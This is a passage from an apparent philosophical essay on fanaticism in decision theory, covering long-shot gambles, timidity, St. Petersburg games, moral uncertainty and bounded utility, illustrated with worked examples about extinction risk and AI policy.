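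| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life on the ticket | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about one half |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | about one in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each swap seems to be an improvement, but the person ends up trading a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of risky options must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, there is some slight drop in probability that no increase in the prize can make up for, however strictly one defines "slight". On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

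If a theory is not timid, then for any ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower probability and a big enough prize. A finite number of such steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If each swap cuts the probability by a thousandth of its current value, as in the devil's offers, 13,809 swaps bring it below one in a million. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. This proof does not assume that people should maximise expected value. A parallel proof covers harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

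Wilkinson uses a similar chain to argue for fanaticism. The key premise is Minimal Tradeoffs, the principle that some fixed proportional cut in the probability of a prize can always be outweighed by a large enough increase in the prize. Wilkinson admits that some people will find it easier to give up this premise than to accept fanaticism, so he offers further arguments.

### What it costs to refuse

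Beckstead and Thomas use a rescue mechanism to challenge timidity, which can sound reasonable because even a slight drop in the chance of winning an enormous prize is a serious matter. The mechanism has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory might hold that no number of lives saved with a probability of 9.9% would be better. But it would clearly be an improvement to alter the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives with a probability of 9.9% and 999 lives with a probability of 0.1%. A second alteration raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such alterations, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 9.9% and nobody otherwise, which is no better than the original mechanism according to the timid theory. To block the argument, a defender of the theory must hold that at some step the loss of one life in the 0.1% case cancels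 a tenfold gain in a case 99 times as likely.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma for any theory that never ranks a long shot with probability ε above a sure good of value v, however large the prize. The theory may still rank the long shot above a smaller sure good, say v/100, when the prize is large enough. Multiplying every value in that comparison by 100 should not change the ranking, since the options keep the same structure. But the sure good is then worth v and the long shot still has probability ε, so the theory must change its ranking. Otherwise, the long shot beats no sure good, however small. Then there must be two probabilities between ε and 1, as close together as one likes, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one. A ceiling on utility leads to the first result and a probability threshold to the second.

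Wilkinson's argument draws on an objection to average utilitarianism from population ethics. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so it implies that whether it is good to have a child depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism face a similar problem. On some of their theories, adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome can change the ranking of two options. A minister who accepts such a theory might need to know how much good there was in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to slow AI down, even though her decision cannot affect the past.

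Beckstead and Thomas give a version involving another galaxy. Suppose that galaxy may already contain a certain number of people. One option would create a trillion times that number here if those people exist. The other would create only that number, in a different case that is a trillion times less likely. The first option looks vastly better. But counting everyone in both places, it offers a much larger population with a very slightly lower probability that anyone exists at all, and every timid theory must sometimes refuse trades of that kind.

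Some theories pass the simpler test, because adding a known amount of value to every outcome never changes their rankings. Wilkinson argues that uncertainty about the past still causes problems for them. Suppose a safe option saves one life, a long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number, and the theory prefers the safe option. The person choosing is unsure how much value there was in ancient Egypt. Her uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, with a 50% chance that the true figure is within a million lives' worth of the curve's centre.

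Saving one life for certain raises the chance that the world's total value reaches the middle of its probability curve by about 0.32 in a million. The long shot raises it by 0.5 in a million, because it succeeds once in a million times and the total would otherwise fall short in half of those cases. If the prize is large enough, the long shot also does better at every other level of value. It then stochastically dominates the safe option, meaning that its chance of reaching each level is at least as high, and higher for some. Few decision theorists would reject a stochastically dominant option, so even an opponent of fanaticism should take the long shot.

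But if archaeologists then established exactly how much value there had been, she would go back to the safe option, whatever the amount. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection, after the study of ancient India, where even more remains to be discovered. It seems irrational for her to choose the long shot when she knows that any discovery would make her regret it.

This last objection works only if there is no limit to how bad the past might have been. If there were a worst case, saving one life would guarantee a total at least one life better than that. The long shot would not guarantee this, so it would not dominate. The objection therefore depends on how a person treats extremely bad pasts that no archaeologist expects to discover. The first version, about known facts, does not need the past to be unlimited in this way and is harder to answer.

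### Each person's prospects, taken separately

Another argument for fanaticism starts from concern for individuals. Its main premise, Anteriority, is that two options are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same lives, including the same chance of never existing.

Suppose a funder can save 100 lives for certain, and that creating 1,000 happy people would be better than that. A machine will draw one of a million tickets. Under the first plan, each ticket creates a different group of 1,000 happy people, so the result is better than saving the 100 whichever ticket is drawn. Under the second plan, ticket number one creates all million groups, a billion people in total, and the other tickets do nothing. Each of these people has a one-in-a-million chance of existing under either plan, so by Anteriority the plans are equally good. The second plan is therefore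 better than saving 100 lives, though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. With more tickets, the same reasoning works for any probability above zero.

The argument also needs transitivity and the principle that an option is better if all its possible outcomes are better than all those of the alternative. Finally, it assumes that adding enough good lives can make any outcome better than any other. People who think that no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering, or that populations of different sizes cannot be compared, will reject this last premise.

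Anteriority is open to doubt because it ignores how people's fates are connected. Suppose humanity survives only in two colonies. Under one plan, there is a 50% chance that both survive and a 50% chance that neither does. Under the other, exactly one survives, with each equally likely to be the survivor. Every colonist has the same prospects under both plans, but someone who cares most about preventing human extinction has a good reason to choose the second. People who refuse long shots often have a similar reason. They want to be confident that things will turn out well enough, and Anteriority rules out that attitude from the start.

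The premises also contradict each other once an option can have infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands tails, and the number of flips determines who exists. In the table, a happy life counts as +1, a miserable life as −1, and a dash means the group does not exist.

| Possible people | Tails on flip 1 (probability 1/2) | Flip 2 (1/4) | Flip 3 (1/8) | Flip 4 (1/16) |
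|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group of 2 | – | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Group of 4 | – | – | +4 | −4 |
| Group of 8 | – | – | – | +8 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The pattern continues forever, with each new group twice as large as the last, and the total is always +1. Swapping happiness and misery throughout gives a second arrangement, whose total is always −1. Everyone is as likely to be happy as to be miserable under both arrangements, so Anteriority implies that the two are equally good. But every possible outcome of the first is better than every possible outcome of the second.

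A defender of fanaticism can consistently apply all the principles only to options with finitely many outcomes, which is all the argument with the tickets requires. But the case for Anteriority was that only individuals' prospects matter, and it is hard to see why that should stop being true when an option has infinitely many outcomes.

### A game worth more than anything it can pay

Gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes also cause trouble for people who accept long shots. In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is again flipped until it lands tails. Suppose the game saves two lives if that happens on the first flip, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds one life to the expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), so the total is infinite. An expected-value maximiser must therefore prefer playing to saving any finite number of lives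 for certain. But the game always saves a finite number, so she values it more highly than any result it could have.

Beckstead and Thomas show that other fanatics face this problem too. Fanaticism implies that a 1/2 chance of some large enough first prize is better than a modest payoff. It also implies that a 1/4 chance of some larger second prize is better than the first prize for certain, that a 1/8 chance of some still larger third prize is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single game that offers all these chances is better than every prize in it.

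Such a preference can lead to a certain loss, in a set-up that decision theorists call a money pump. Suppose a fanatic who maximises expected value can choose between two games that depend on the same blue coin. If the coin first lands tails on flip n, the better game saves 2ⁿ + 2 lives and the worse one saves 2ⁿ + 1. If she picks the better game, she can then swap her result for a new game, which saves 2ⁿ lives if a green coin first lands tails on flip n. Her blue result will always be finite, so she will always prefer the green game. She can foresee this, so her choice at the start is between the worse blue game and the green one. She picks the worse blue game, and always saves one life fewer than if she had picked the better one and kept the result.

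She could resolve at the start not to swap. But when the time came she would prefer the green game, and it is unclear why her earlier plan should bind her. She could also accept that nobody can be safe from such losses when the possible prizes have no limit. That is a fair reply, but it weakens the case against people who reject fanaticism. She knows she will want to swap no matter what she learns about the blue coin, and Wilkinson found this kind of predictable reversal absurd in them.

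Fanatics must also give priority to infinite prizes. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a sure good, then the same chance of an infinite prize is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably keep spending nearly everything they had to search for it, even though they could build a finite utopia instead.

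### Small changes to large probabilities

People seldom choose between a sure thing and a tiny chance. As Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance already, and one vote raises it very slightly. A safety project might likewise lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.9999%. Catastrophe and survival are both realistic possibilities with or without the project, which changes their probabilities by only one in a million. Anyone who objects to sacrificing a sure benefit for a one-in-a-million chance of a vast one will probably object to sacrificing it for this project too.

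Tarsney therefore defines a general form of anti-fanaticism. It says that, for some large enough improvement and some small enough probability, adding the improvement to every possible outcome is always better than shifting the probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes are. For example, it might always be better to give someone 20 more happy years than to shift a one-in-a-billion probability from extinction to utopia.

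This position leads to a circular ranking of options. In the table, four states of the world are equally likely, and the numbers count improvements over some starting point. To keep the table small, we treat 25% as a small probability.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After trade 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After trade 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
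| After trade 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| After trade 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each trade adds one improvement in every state and then takes five away in a single state. A general anti-fanatic accepts every trade, because she gets a sure improvement and gives up only a small probability of something much better. She began with five improvements and, after four trades, has four for certain. If a probability must be as low as one in a million to count as small, the table needs a million states, and the trades take her from 1,000,001 improvements to 1,000,000.

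Besides general anti-fanaticism, the proof needs only three premises: any outcome could be at least slightly better, a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, and rational preferences do not form a circle. Tarsney thinks the third is the easiest to give up, since someone who ignores only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have a circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. But even giving that up seems too much to accept, and Tarsney rejects general anti-fanaticism. A ceiling on utility and the most promising forms of small-probability discounting usually avoid the circle, but only because they sometimes favour a tiny shift in probability over a sure improvement.

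Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should be permissivists, who hold that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. Tarsney's preferred version allows a person to have no settled preference between many of these options and to form commitments through the choices she makes. She could accept the first three trades in the table, which would commit her to ranking her new position at least as high as her starting one. She would then have to refuse the fourth, because it would leave her certain to be worse off than when she started. More liberal versions also allow a firm policy, such as a ceiling on utility high enough to make her behave almost like a fanatic.

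Permissivism avoids the worst results on both sides, but it gives a minister little help. Two ministers with the same evidence and the same moral view could fund opposite projects, and neither would be irrational. If that is right, a government has to give its citizens other grounds for its attitude to long shots.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) rejects fanaticism outright. Barrett considers fanaticism so implausible that only very strong arguments could justify it, and finds the available ones too weak. Some count only against certain moderate theories, such as those with a ceiling on utility. Others raise problems for every moderate theory, but fanatics have nearly identical problems. The fanatic who will swap her blue result whatever it is is one example.

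Barrett leans towards difference-making discounting, which ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. Suppose a charity would save 1,000 lives for certain, while a research project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Suppose also that 10²⁷ happy lives have a 1% chance of existing whatever the donor does. A rule that ignores tiny probabilities of total outcomes can then no longer ignore the vast population, because its probability is at least 1%. The donation still has only a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making the difference, so difference-making discounting favours the charity.

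This rule also makes ancient Egypt irrelevant, since Egypt is the same whatever the donor chooses. But it then requires choosing the safe option even where the long shot stochastically dominates it, which violates a principle that hardly anyone wants to reject. The rule can also lead to a certain loss over a series of choices. If each choice is compared with what the person has at that point, someone following the rule will accept every trade in a large enough version of Tarsney's table and be certain to lose overall.

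Barrett's more general claim, that fanatics cannot win the argument by listing problems with their opponents' views, is convincing and does not depend on this particular rule. Moderates can therefore keep looking for a better rule, but a minister has to use one that already exists.

### The same chain with moral views

Moral uncertainty can make fanaticism harder to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who maximises expected utility, takes seriously only moral theories that do the same, and follows those theories whenever they all agree. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her utilities must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with a positive weight for each. If one theory's utilities have no upper limit, neither does the sum, however small that theory's weight, unless another theory cancels it out. Without such cancellation, any credence in a fanatical theory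 makes her a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas note that she could avoid this by following only her favourite theory. A robustness requirement also avoids it, because someone who uses one does not rank options by expected utility.

The devil's chain shows the drawback of this escape. Suppose the minister divides her credence equally among 1,000 moral views that differ only about which kinds of digital mind matter. Proposal 0 helps one mind, of a kind that matters on every view. Proposal 1 helps ten minds, of a kind that matters on 999 of the views. Each later proposal helps ten times as many minds as the one before, but they matter on one view fewer, so the credence behind the proposal falls by 0.001. On views where those minds don't matter, the proposal wastes money and scores −1.

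| Proposal | Credence in views that favour it | Score on those views | Expected choiceworthiness | Passes an 80% threshold? | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 10²⁰⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁹⁹ | Yes | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 201 | 0.799 | 10²⁰¹ | about 8 × 10²⁰⁰ | No | 10²⁰¹ |
| 499 | 0.501 | 10⁴⁹⁹ | about 5 × 10⁴⁹⁸ | No | 10⁴⁹⁹ |
| 501 | 0.499 | 10⁵⁰¹ | about 5 × 10⁵⁰⁰ | No | −1 |
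| 999 | 0.001 | 10⁹⁹⁹ | about 10⁹⁹⁶ | No | −1 |

Expected choiceworthiness rises at every step, so a minister who maximises it will take the reckless option in the trilemma and choose proposal 999, which she is 99.9% confident is a waste of money.

The 80% threshold stops the chain between proposals 200 and 201. Proposal 201 does ten times as much good on almost all the same views, but no finite increase in its score would make it pass. Strict unanimity stops the chain at the first step, because one view in a thousand counts against proposal 1. The mean with a 1% trim lets the chain run to proposal 989, which has 1.1% of her credence behind it, and gives proposal 990 a negative score. All these rules are timid about moral credence. They satisfy transitivity but violate Minimal Tradeoffs.

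The median is timid too, and its jump comes at the halfway point. Since the median ignores the size of a minority's stakes, no larger benefit could make proposal 501 acceptable. Proposal 499 would likewise keep its median of 10⁴⁹⁹ even if it were catastrophic according to the 499 views against it. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the verdict under either the median or the threshold, so both avoid the first half of Wilkinson's dilemma, but they face the second half, an extreme sensitivity to small differences, here a thousandth of the minister's credence.

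She could instead compare the proposals two at a time and choose the one favoured by views with more total credence, ignoring views that are indifferent. Proposal 1 beats proposal 0 by 999 views to 1, proposal 2 beats proposal 1 by 998 to 1, and so on up to proposal 998, which beats proposal 997 by 2 to 1. But proposal 0 beats proposal 998 by 998 to 2. This rule therefore accepts every small trade but violates transitivity.

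Tarsney's circle has a counterpart with moral views in place of states of the world. Suppose the minister considers 1,000 policies one after another. Each policy is worth −1,000 on one view, a different one each time, and +1 on all the others. She has 99.9% credence in the views on which a given policy is beneficial, so each policy passes the threshold, a majority vote, the median and the trimmed mean. After all 1,000 policies, the total on each view is 999 units gained and 1,000 lost. Her rule has approved every step towards a result that is worse than doing nothing on every view. Strict unanimity would have rejected each policy, as would expected choiceworthiness, which is −0.001 for each one.

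Screening does better on the Egypt objection, at least where the facts are known. If total value is a simple sum on every view, and the minister scores each proposal by the difference it makes compared with doing nothing, whatever happened in Egypt cancels out. She has to take the median of these differences, however. If she scored whole worlds, the scores would include each view's estimate of the value of the past, and one view might determine the result only because its estimate for ancient Egypt fell in the middle.

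Supporters of screening have one good reply to the charge of timidity, which is that moral views may have no common scale. The devil's offers are hard to refuse because a year of happy life is the same thing on every ticket. If moral views have no common scale, nothing settles whether a gain on 999 of them makes up for a loss on the remaining one, so refusing that trade is less strange than refusing the devil's. But the reply fails here because these views disagree only about which minds matter, and helping a mind that matters is worth the same on all of them.

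If the minister classed her doubts about the minds as factual, every moral view would face the same chain of probabilities. If the views all maximised expected value without a ceiling, proposal 999 would pass unanimously. Screening therefore faces the same objections that critics raise against its rivals. It can hold back an improbable moral view only by being timid or by ranking options in a circle, and a minister whose views were all fanatical would still choose the worse blue game with every view's approval.

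## Bounded utility

If no prize could count for more than a fixed amount, the minister would no longer value a St. Petersburg game more than every prize it offers, whatever her moral views. Such a limit is the standard remedy in decision theory. But people who propose one can mean three different things, and the differences affect which long shots it rules out.

### Where the ceiling goes

The simplest proposal is that moral value has a limit. Beyond some point, extra happy lives make the world hardly any better, so a future with 10⁵⁰ of them is about as good as one with 10²⁰. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example that makes this view attractive. In its "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, with hardly any suffering among animals. Few people would swap this utopia for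 a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

Beckstead and Thomas doubt that value has such a limit, because many popular theories of value don't include one. Giving priority to the badly off or caring about equality doesn't create one. They find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, since another year of misery seems no less bad when it follows many others.

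A person can also accept that value is unlimited and put the ceiling on utility, the number she uses to weigh risky outcomes. She then agrees that 10⁵⁰ happy lives are vastly better than 10²⁰, but she would take almost no extra risk to get them. In expected utility theory, this is an extreme form of risk aversion. But risk aversion alone doesn't guarantee a ceiling. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's rival theory, cautious people adjust the probabilities instead, for instance by squaring them. A one-in-a-million chance of 10⁵⁰ lives then counts as one in a trillion, which is still worth 10³⁸ lives.

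The standard axioms of expected utility theory imply that utility has a ceiling, as Kosonen explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). According to the Continuity axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is worse than B. Without a ceiling, A could be a St. Petersburg game with infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing it, however small, would then beat B, and the axiom would fail. This is a serious argument for a ceiling, but it doesn't determine the height, which could correspond to a thousand lives or to 10⁶⁰.

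The last proposal is to cap the score that each moral view gives an option, before combining the views. This limits each view's influence on the decision, but a long shot may still win because the cap applies after the prize has been weighted by its probability. The minister's physics project, with its one-in-10¹⁵ chance of an enormous prize, scored 999 on every view. Capping the scores at 100 would still leave it ahead of the safety standards, which scored 50. Capping the prize itself at 100 units would lower the project's score to about −1, because such a small chance of winning it would be worth almost nothing.

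### A worked example

Suppose someone's utility for v good lives is u(v) = v/(v + K), where K is 10¹⁰ lives. Her utility stays below 1 and equals 1/2 when v = K.

| Option | Expected number of lives | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 1 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10,000 lives for certain | 10⁴ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| A one-in-a-million chance of 10⁵⁰ lives | 10⁴⁴ | about 10⁻⁶ |
| A billion lives for certain | 10⁹ | about 0.09 |

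The long shot is worth about 10,000 lives, so it is worse than a billion lives for certain but better than one. A larger prize would add almost nothing to its value. In general, a small probability p of an unlimited prize is worth about pK lives. If Pascal had a utility function like this for happy days, with the same K, he would give the mugger at most a millionth of a happy day. Kosonen notes that a person with bounded utility always pays the mugger something, and that the payments could add up if the mugger kept coming back.

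The result depends heavily on K. If K were 10¹⁶, the same long shot would be worth about ten billion lives and would outweigh the billion.

The probability at which a gamble on an enormous prize is as good as saving one life also depends on how many good lives the world already contains. If there are w, saving one more raises utility by K/((w + K)(w + K + 1)), and a probability p of the prize raises expected utility by about pK/(w + K). The two are equal when p is about 1/(w + K).

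With nothing in the background, this threshold is about 10⁻¹⁰. If the world has already contained 10¹¹ good lives, roughly the number of people who have ever been born, it falls to about 9 × 10⁻¹². Someone offered a 2 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of the prize should therefore save the one life in the first case and take the gamble in the second. This is a numerical example of the objection about ancient Egypt, since the more good lives the past contains, the more willing she is to gamble.

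For a prize of V lives, the threshold is about 1/(K + w) + 1/V, compared with 1/V for an expected-value maximiser. As the background grows, the first term shrinks and the ceiling makes less and less difference. If distant civilisations already contain 10⁶⁰ good lives, someone with this utility function treats a chance of 10⁵⁰ more almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the general point that a curve is nearly straight over the short distance someone can move along it. A ceiling on the total value of the world may therefore give little protection against fanaticism in a universe with many inhabitants.

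### Near the ceiling and near the floor

A trillion good lives have a utility of about 0.9901 in this example. The person would therefore rather have a trillion for certain than a 99% chance of any larger number, such as 10⁵⁰.

This caution can have stranger results. In a case that Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, two options depend on a fair coin flip. The first gives a huge number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second gives vastly more happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. If the lives in the first option already bring utility close enough to its ceiling, the extra lives in the second count for less than the extra headache.

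If utility levels off in the same way near a lower bound, people should take reckless gambles to avoid bad outcomes. Suppose v miserable lives have a utility of −v/(v + K), with K = 10¹⁰. A trillion miserable lives for certain then have a utility of about −0.9901, while a 99% chance of 10⁵⁰ miserable lives, and otherwise none, has an expected utility of about −0.99. The gamble is better on this view because it has a 1% chance of avoiding the misery, and the extra victims barely lower the utility. Anyone whose main concern about AI is that it might create vast numbers of suffering minds would prefer the certain trillion. Removing the lower bound avoids this problem, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh everything else.

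A ceiling on utility can also make remote possibilities dominate decisions, which it was supposed to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was wonderful but cannot rule out that an earlier generation forged the records. Suppose the records show 10¹⁶ good lives, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that they are false and the true total is about zero. In the worked example, an extra life is worth about 10¹² times as much if the records are false. A plan that helps one person only if the records are false therefore has about 100 times the expected utility of a plan that helps a million people only if the records are genuine, so the people of this utopia would act on the unlikely possibility of forgery.

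### Worse for someone and better for nobody

Kosonen proves that a total utilitarian who uses bounded utility must sometimes choose options that are worse for some people and better for no one. The numbers below show how this can happen in the worked example.

Suppose a coin flip that nobody can influence will give ten billion strangers good lives if it lands heads and neutral lives if it lands tails. Alice can have a treatment that will give her 30 more good years on heads and take away ten on tails. The treatment is a good bet for her and affects no one else. But when the strangers have good lives, the utility curve is only a quarter as steep as it is at zero, so her 30 years count as 7.5. That is less than the ten she might lose, so a planner with this utility function would refuse her the treatment.

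Making Alice more cautious about her own life doesn't solve the problem. She could apply the planner's own utility function to her own years and still want the treatment, because the value of one person's life is far below the ceiling. The planner is more cautious than Alice only because the planner also counts the strangers' lives.

This violates the principle that an option is better if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else. Some people reject that principle, and they may have good reasons in cases where it matters how people's fates are connected, as when humanity survives in only two colonies. But Alice's treatment doesn't affect whether humanity survives or how fairly anyone is treated. It is hard to explain to her why 30 years of her life should matter less because strangers are doing well.

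### A tiny cut in extinction risk

The person in the worked example refused to give up a billion lives for a one-in-a-million chance of 10⁵⁰, but she might still make sacrifices for a small reduction in extinction risk. Tarsney points out that a bounded utility maximiser can be very willing to do so, depending on how likely a good future already is.

Suppose that humanity will have 10⁵⁰ good lives if it survives this century and none otherwise. An agent whose utility is bounded at 1 can either lower the risk of extinction or provide a billion extra good lives now, whatever happens later. If humanity survives, total utility will be almost 1 anyway, so the billion lives will add practically nothing. They matter only if humanity dies out, when they are worth about 1/11. If the risk of extinction is r, their expected utility is therefore about r/11, and lowering the risk by more than that is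 better.

| Risk of extinction at the start | Smallest cut that beats a billion lives for certain |
|---|---|
| Almost 100% | about 9 percentage points |
| 10% | about 0.9 percentage points |
| One in a million | about one in 11 million |

An agent with bounded utility may refuse to give up a billion lives for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing otherwise certain extinction, yet give up a billion lives to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. In both cases, the sacrifice lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, and the prize is the same.

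The ceiling still makes her choices less extreme than those of an expected-value maximiser, who would give up the billion lives to reduce extinction risk by just over 10⁻⁴¹. But someone who adopts bounded utility to avoid sacrificing sure benefits for tiny changes in extinction risk may find that it requires such sacrifices, especially if she is optimistic about humanity's prospects.

### One unbounded theory is enough

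So far the person choosing has been certain that the ceiling is correct. Suppose instead that the minister has a credence of 0.999 in a total view with this ceiling and 0.001 in one without it, and that both views assign the same value to the first life saved. On the view without a ceiling, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10⁵⁰ lives is worth 10⁴⁴ lives. Multiplying by her credence in that view gives 10⁴¹, compared with about 10⁹ for saving a billion lives for certain. The billion lives would have the higher expected value only if her credence in the unbounded view were below about 10⁻³⁵.

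Baker uses this problem to argue against putting a bound inside each moral theory. If the minister adds a ceiling to total utilitarianism, she only creates a rival theory, and she probably still has some credence in the original. The original does not look confused, either. Baker cites the philosopher Bradley Monton's observation that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each of them would matter as much as those already counted. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion through Harsanyi's theorem, without assuming that the theories share a scale.

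Someone might reply that any rational person's utility function is bounded, so a moral theory that people can rationally follow must be bounded too. Baker accepts the inference for the sake of argument but doubts the premise. It seems rational to care as much about the thousandth extra happy day as about the first, and to be neutral about risk when pursuing them. The argument from Continuity gives some reason to think that rational utility must be bounded, but hardly enough to be certain. If the minister is uncertain, she still gives the unbounded theory some credence. To stop that theory from determining the outcome, she has to impose an external limit on all the views at once.

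### Capping every view

Applied to the minister's original table, a cap of plus or minus 100 changes only the scores on the digital-population view.

| Proposal | Present-people view (0.6) | Moderate future view (0.399) | Digital-population view (0.001) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | +10 | +20 | −100 | about 13.9 |
| Grant | −1 | −1 | +100 | about −0.9 |

The slowdown passes and the grant fails, as she hoped. Baker considers a smoother version, in which a score of x counts as 100 × tanh(x/100), which is close to x when x is small and levels off at 100 when x is large. The slowdown then scores about 13.8. In Baker's own case of a moderate and a fanatical view, the moderate option comes out ahead by about 10 to 5.

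Unlike a robustness requirement, a cap doesn't depend on agreement between views, and it gives no view a veto. The digital view can change a proposal's total by at most 0.1, so it can reverse the order of two proposals only if the other views leave them within 0.2 of each other. If the minister's credence in the digital view rose to 0.02, the grant would score about +1 and beat doing nothing, even though she would still have 98% credence in views that count against it, and a majority rule would reject it. The slowdown would still score much higher, at about 11.7.

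The cap also preserves some information about stakes. The plan for rapid deployment, which passed under the weighted median, scores about −39 with the cap if the digital view is neutral. A higher cap preserves more of this information. The minister is maximising expected choiceworthiness if the cap is far above every score, but holding a vote weighted by credence if it is below every score.

Baker's first objection is that a cap erases any differences above it. In the earlier case of two views that both see high stakes, both scores are capped at 100, and the view with a tenth of the stakes wins by 51 to 49. A higher cap would fix this case, but the problem would recur with larger numbers.

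Any particular cap is hard to justify. In the minister's case, every cap below 999 gives the same verdicts, but with a cap above about 7,500 the grant comes first. Continuity supports having some cap on utility but no particular one. Risk aversion might justify a low cap, but the minister would have to be extremely averse to risk, and Baker thinks she should be unsure whether that much caution is appropriate. Averaging over possible caps causes the same problem as averaging over rules did, since a 1% chance that the cap should be ten million instead of 100 is enough to put the grant first again. If she refuses to average over caps, she needs an argument for her chosen cap other than that it gives the verdict she wants.

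Human error is a better argument for a cap, but it supports one that varies with the quality of the evidence. On Karnofsky's approach, a score of a million should count for more when it rests on careful and varied evidence than when it rests on a chain of guesses, whereas a uniform cap treats both scores alike.

The effect of a cap on scores also depends on what counts as one decision. If the minister splits the slowdown into 1,000 orders, each with a thousandth of the effect, each order scores +0.01, +0.02 and −1,000. After capping, the total for each order is about −0.09, so she rejects them all, although she would have approved the whole policy as a single decision. She could apply the cap to the combined effect of everything she does in office. But then the verdict on the slowdown would depend on how close her earlier decisions had brought each view's score to the cap, much as it depended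 on ancient Egypt when the cap applied to the value of the world.

### Extinction risk and other ways to improve the future

*Beyond Existential Risk* examines Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A low ceiling on value seems to support the rule. If almost every surviving civilisation ends up near the ceiling, making a good future somewhat better achieves little, and survival is nearly all that matters.

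In the paper's main example, there is a 1% risk this century that terrorists will use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. Without a ceiling on utility, the world government is a mistake, because a 99% chance of the future's full value is better than a guarantee of 95% of it. With the ceiling from the worked example and a future worth 10¹⁶ good lives, losing the 5% lowers utility by only about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the world government is clearly better.

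But the ceiling supports this conclusion only if it falls within a fairly narrow range. The table shows the utility of three totals for different values of K, counting every life as good.

| K | The 10¹¹ people born so far | An Earth-only future of 10¹⁶ lives | A digital future of 10⁵² lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.91 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.00001 | 0.5 | almost 1 |
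| 10⁵² | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.5 |

If K is 10¹⁰, the past has already brought the world most of the way to the ceiling, and a long future can add less than a tenth of the maximum. If K is 10¹⁶ or more, the kind of future humanity has matters a great deal. K has to be around 10¹³ for survival to matter enormously while the kind of future hardly matters. Even then, a large enough population elsewhere in the universe would make the utility curve almost straight over the range that humanity can affect, and the world government would again be a mistake.

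The paper also argues that badness has no floor. It describes a future in which the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. A new technology might bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering begins, but if it failed, there would be ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. With a floor like the one in the worked example and a trillion victims without the technology, a chance of just under 1% would be enough.

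However, a ceiling without a floor leads to fanaticism about harms, and the ceiling makes this worse by limiting the good that could outweigh them. Humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If the common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, a future that used all those stars to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gives such a future a probability above one in 10²² must conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

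The paper concludes that reducing existential risk is still important but should not be the only priority. It recommends work on decisions that could become permanent this century, such as who controls advanced AI, what rights digital beings have and who may claim resources in space. Some of this work would matter even with a ceiling on utility. If different groups divide up the stars, a few well-run societies might be enough to reach the ceiling, but preventing the others from creating misery would still be valuable.

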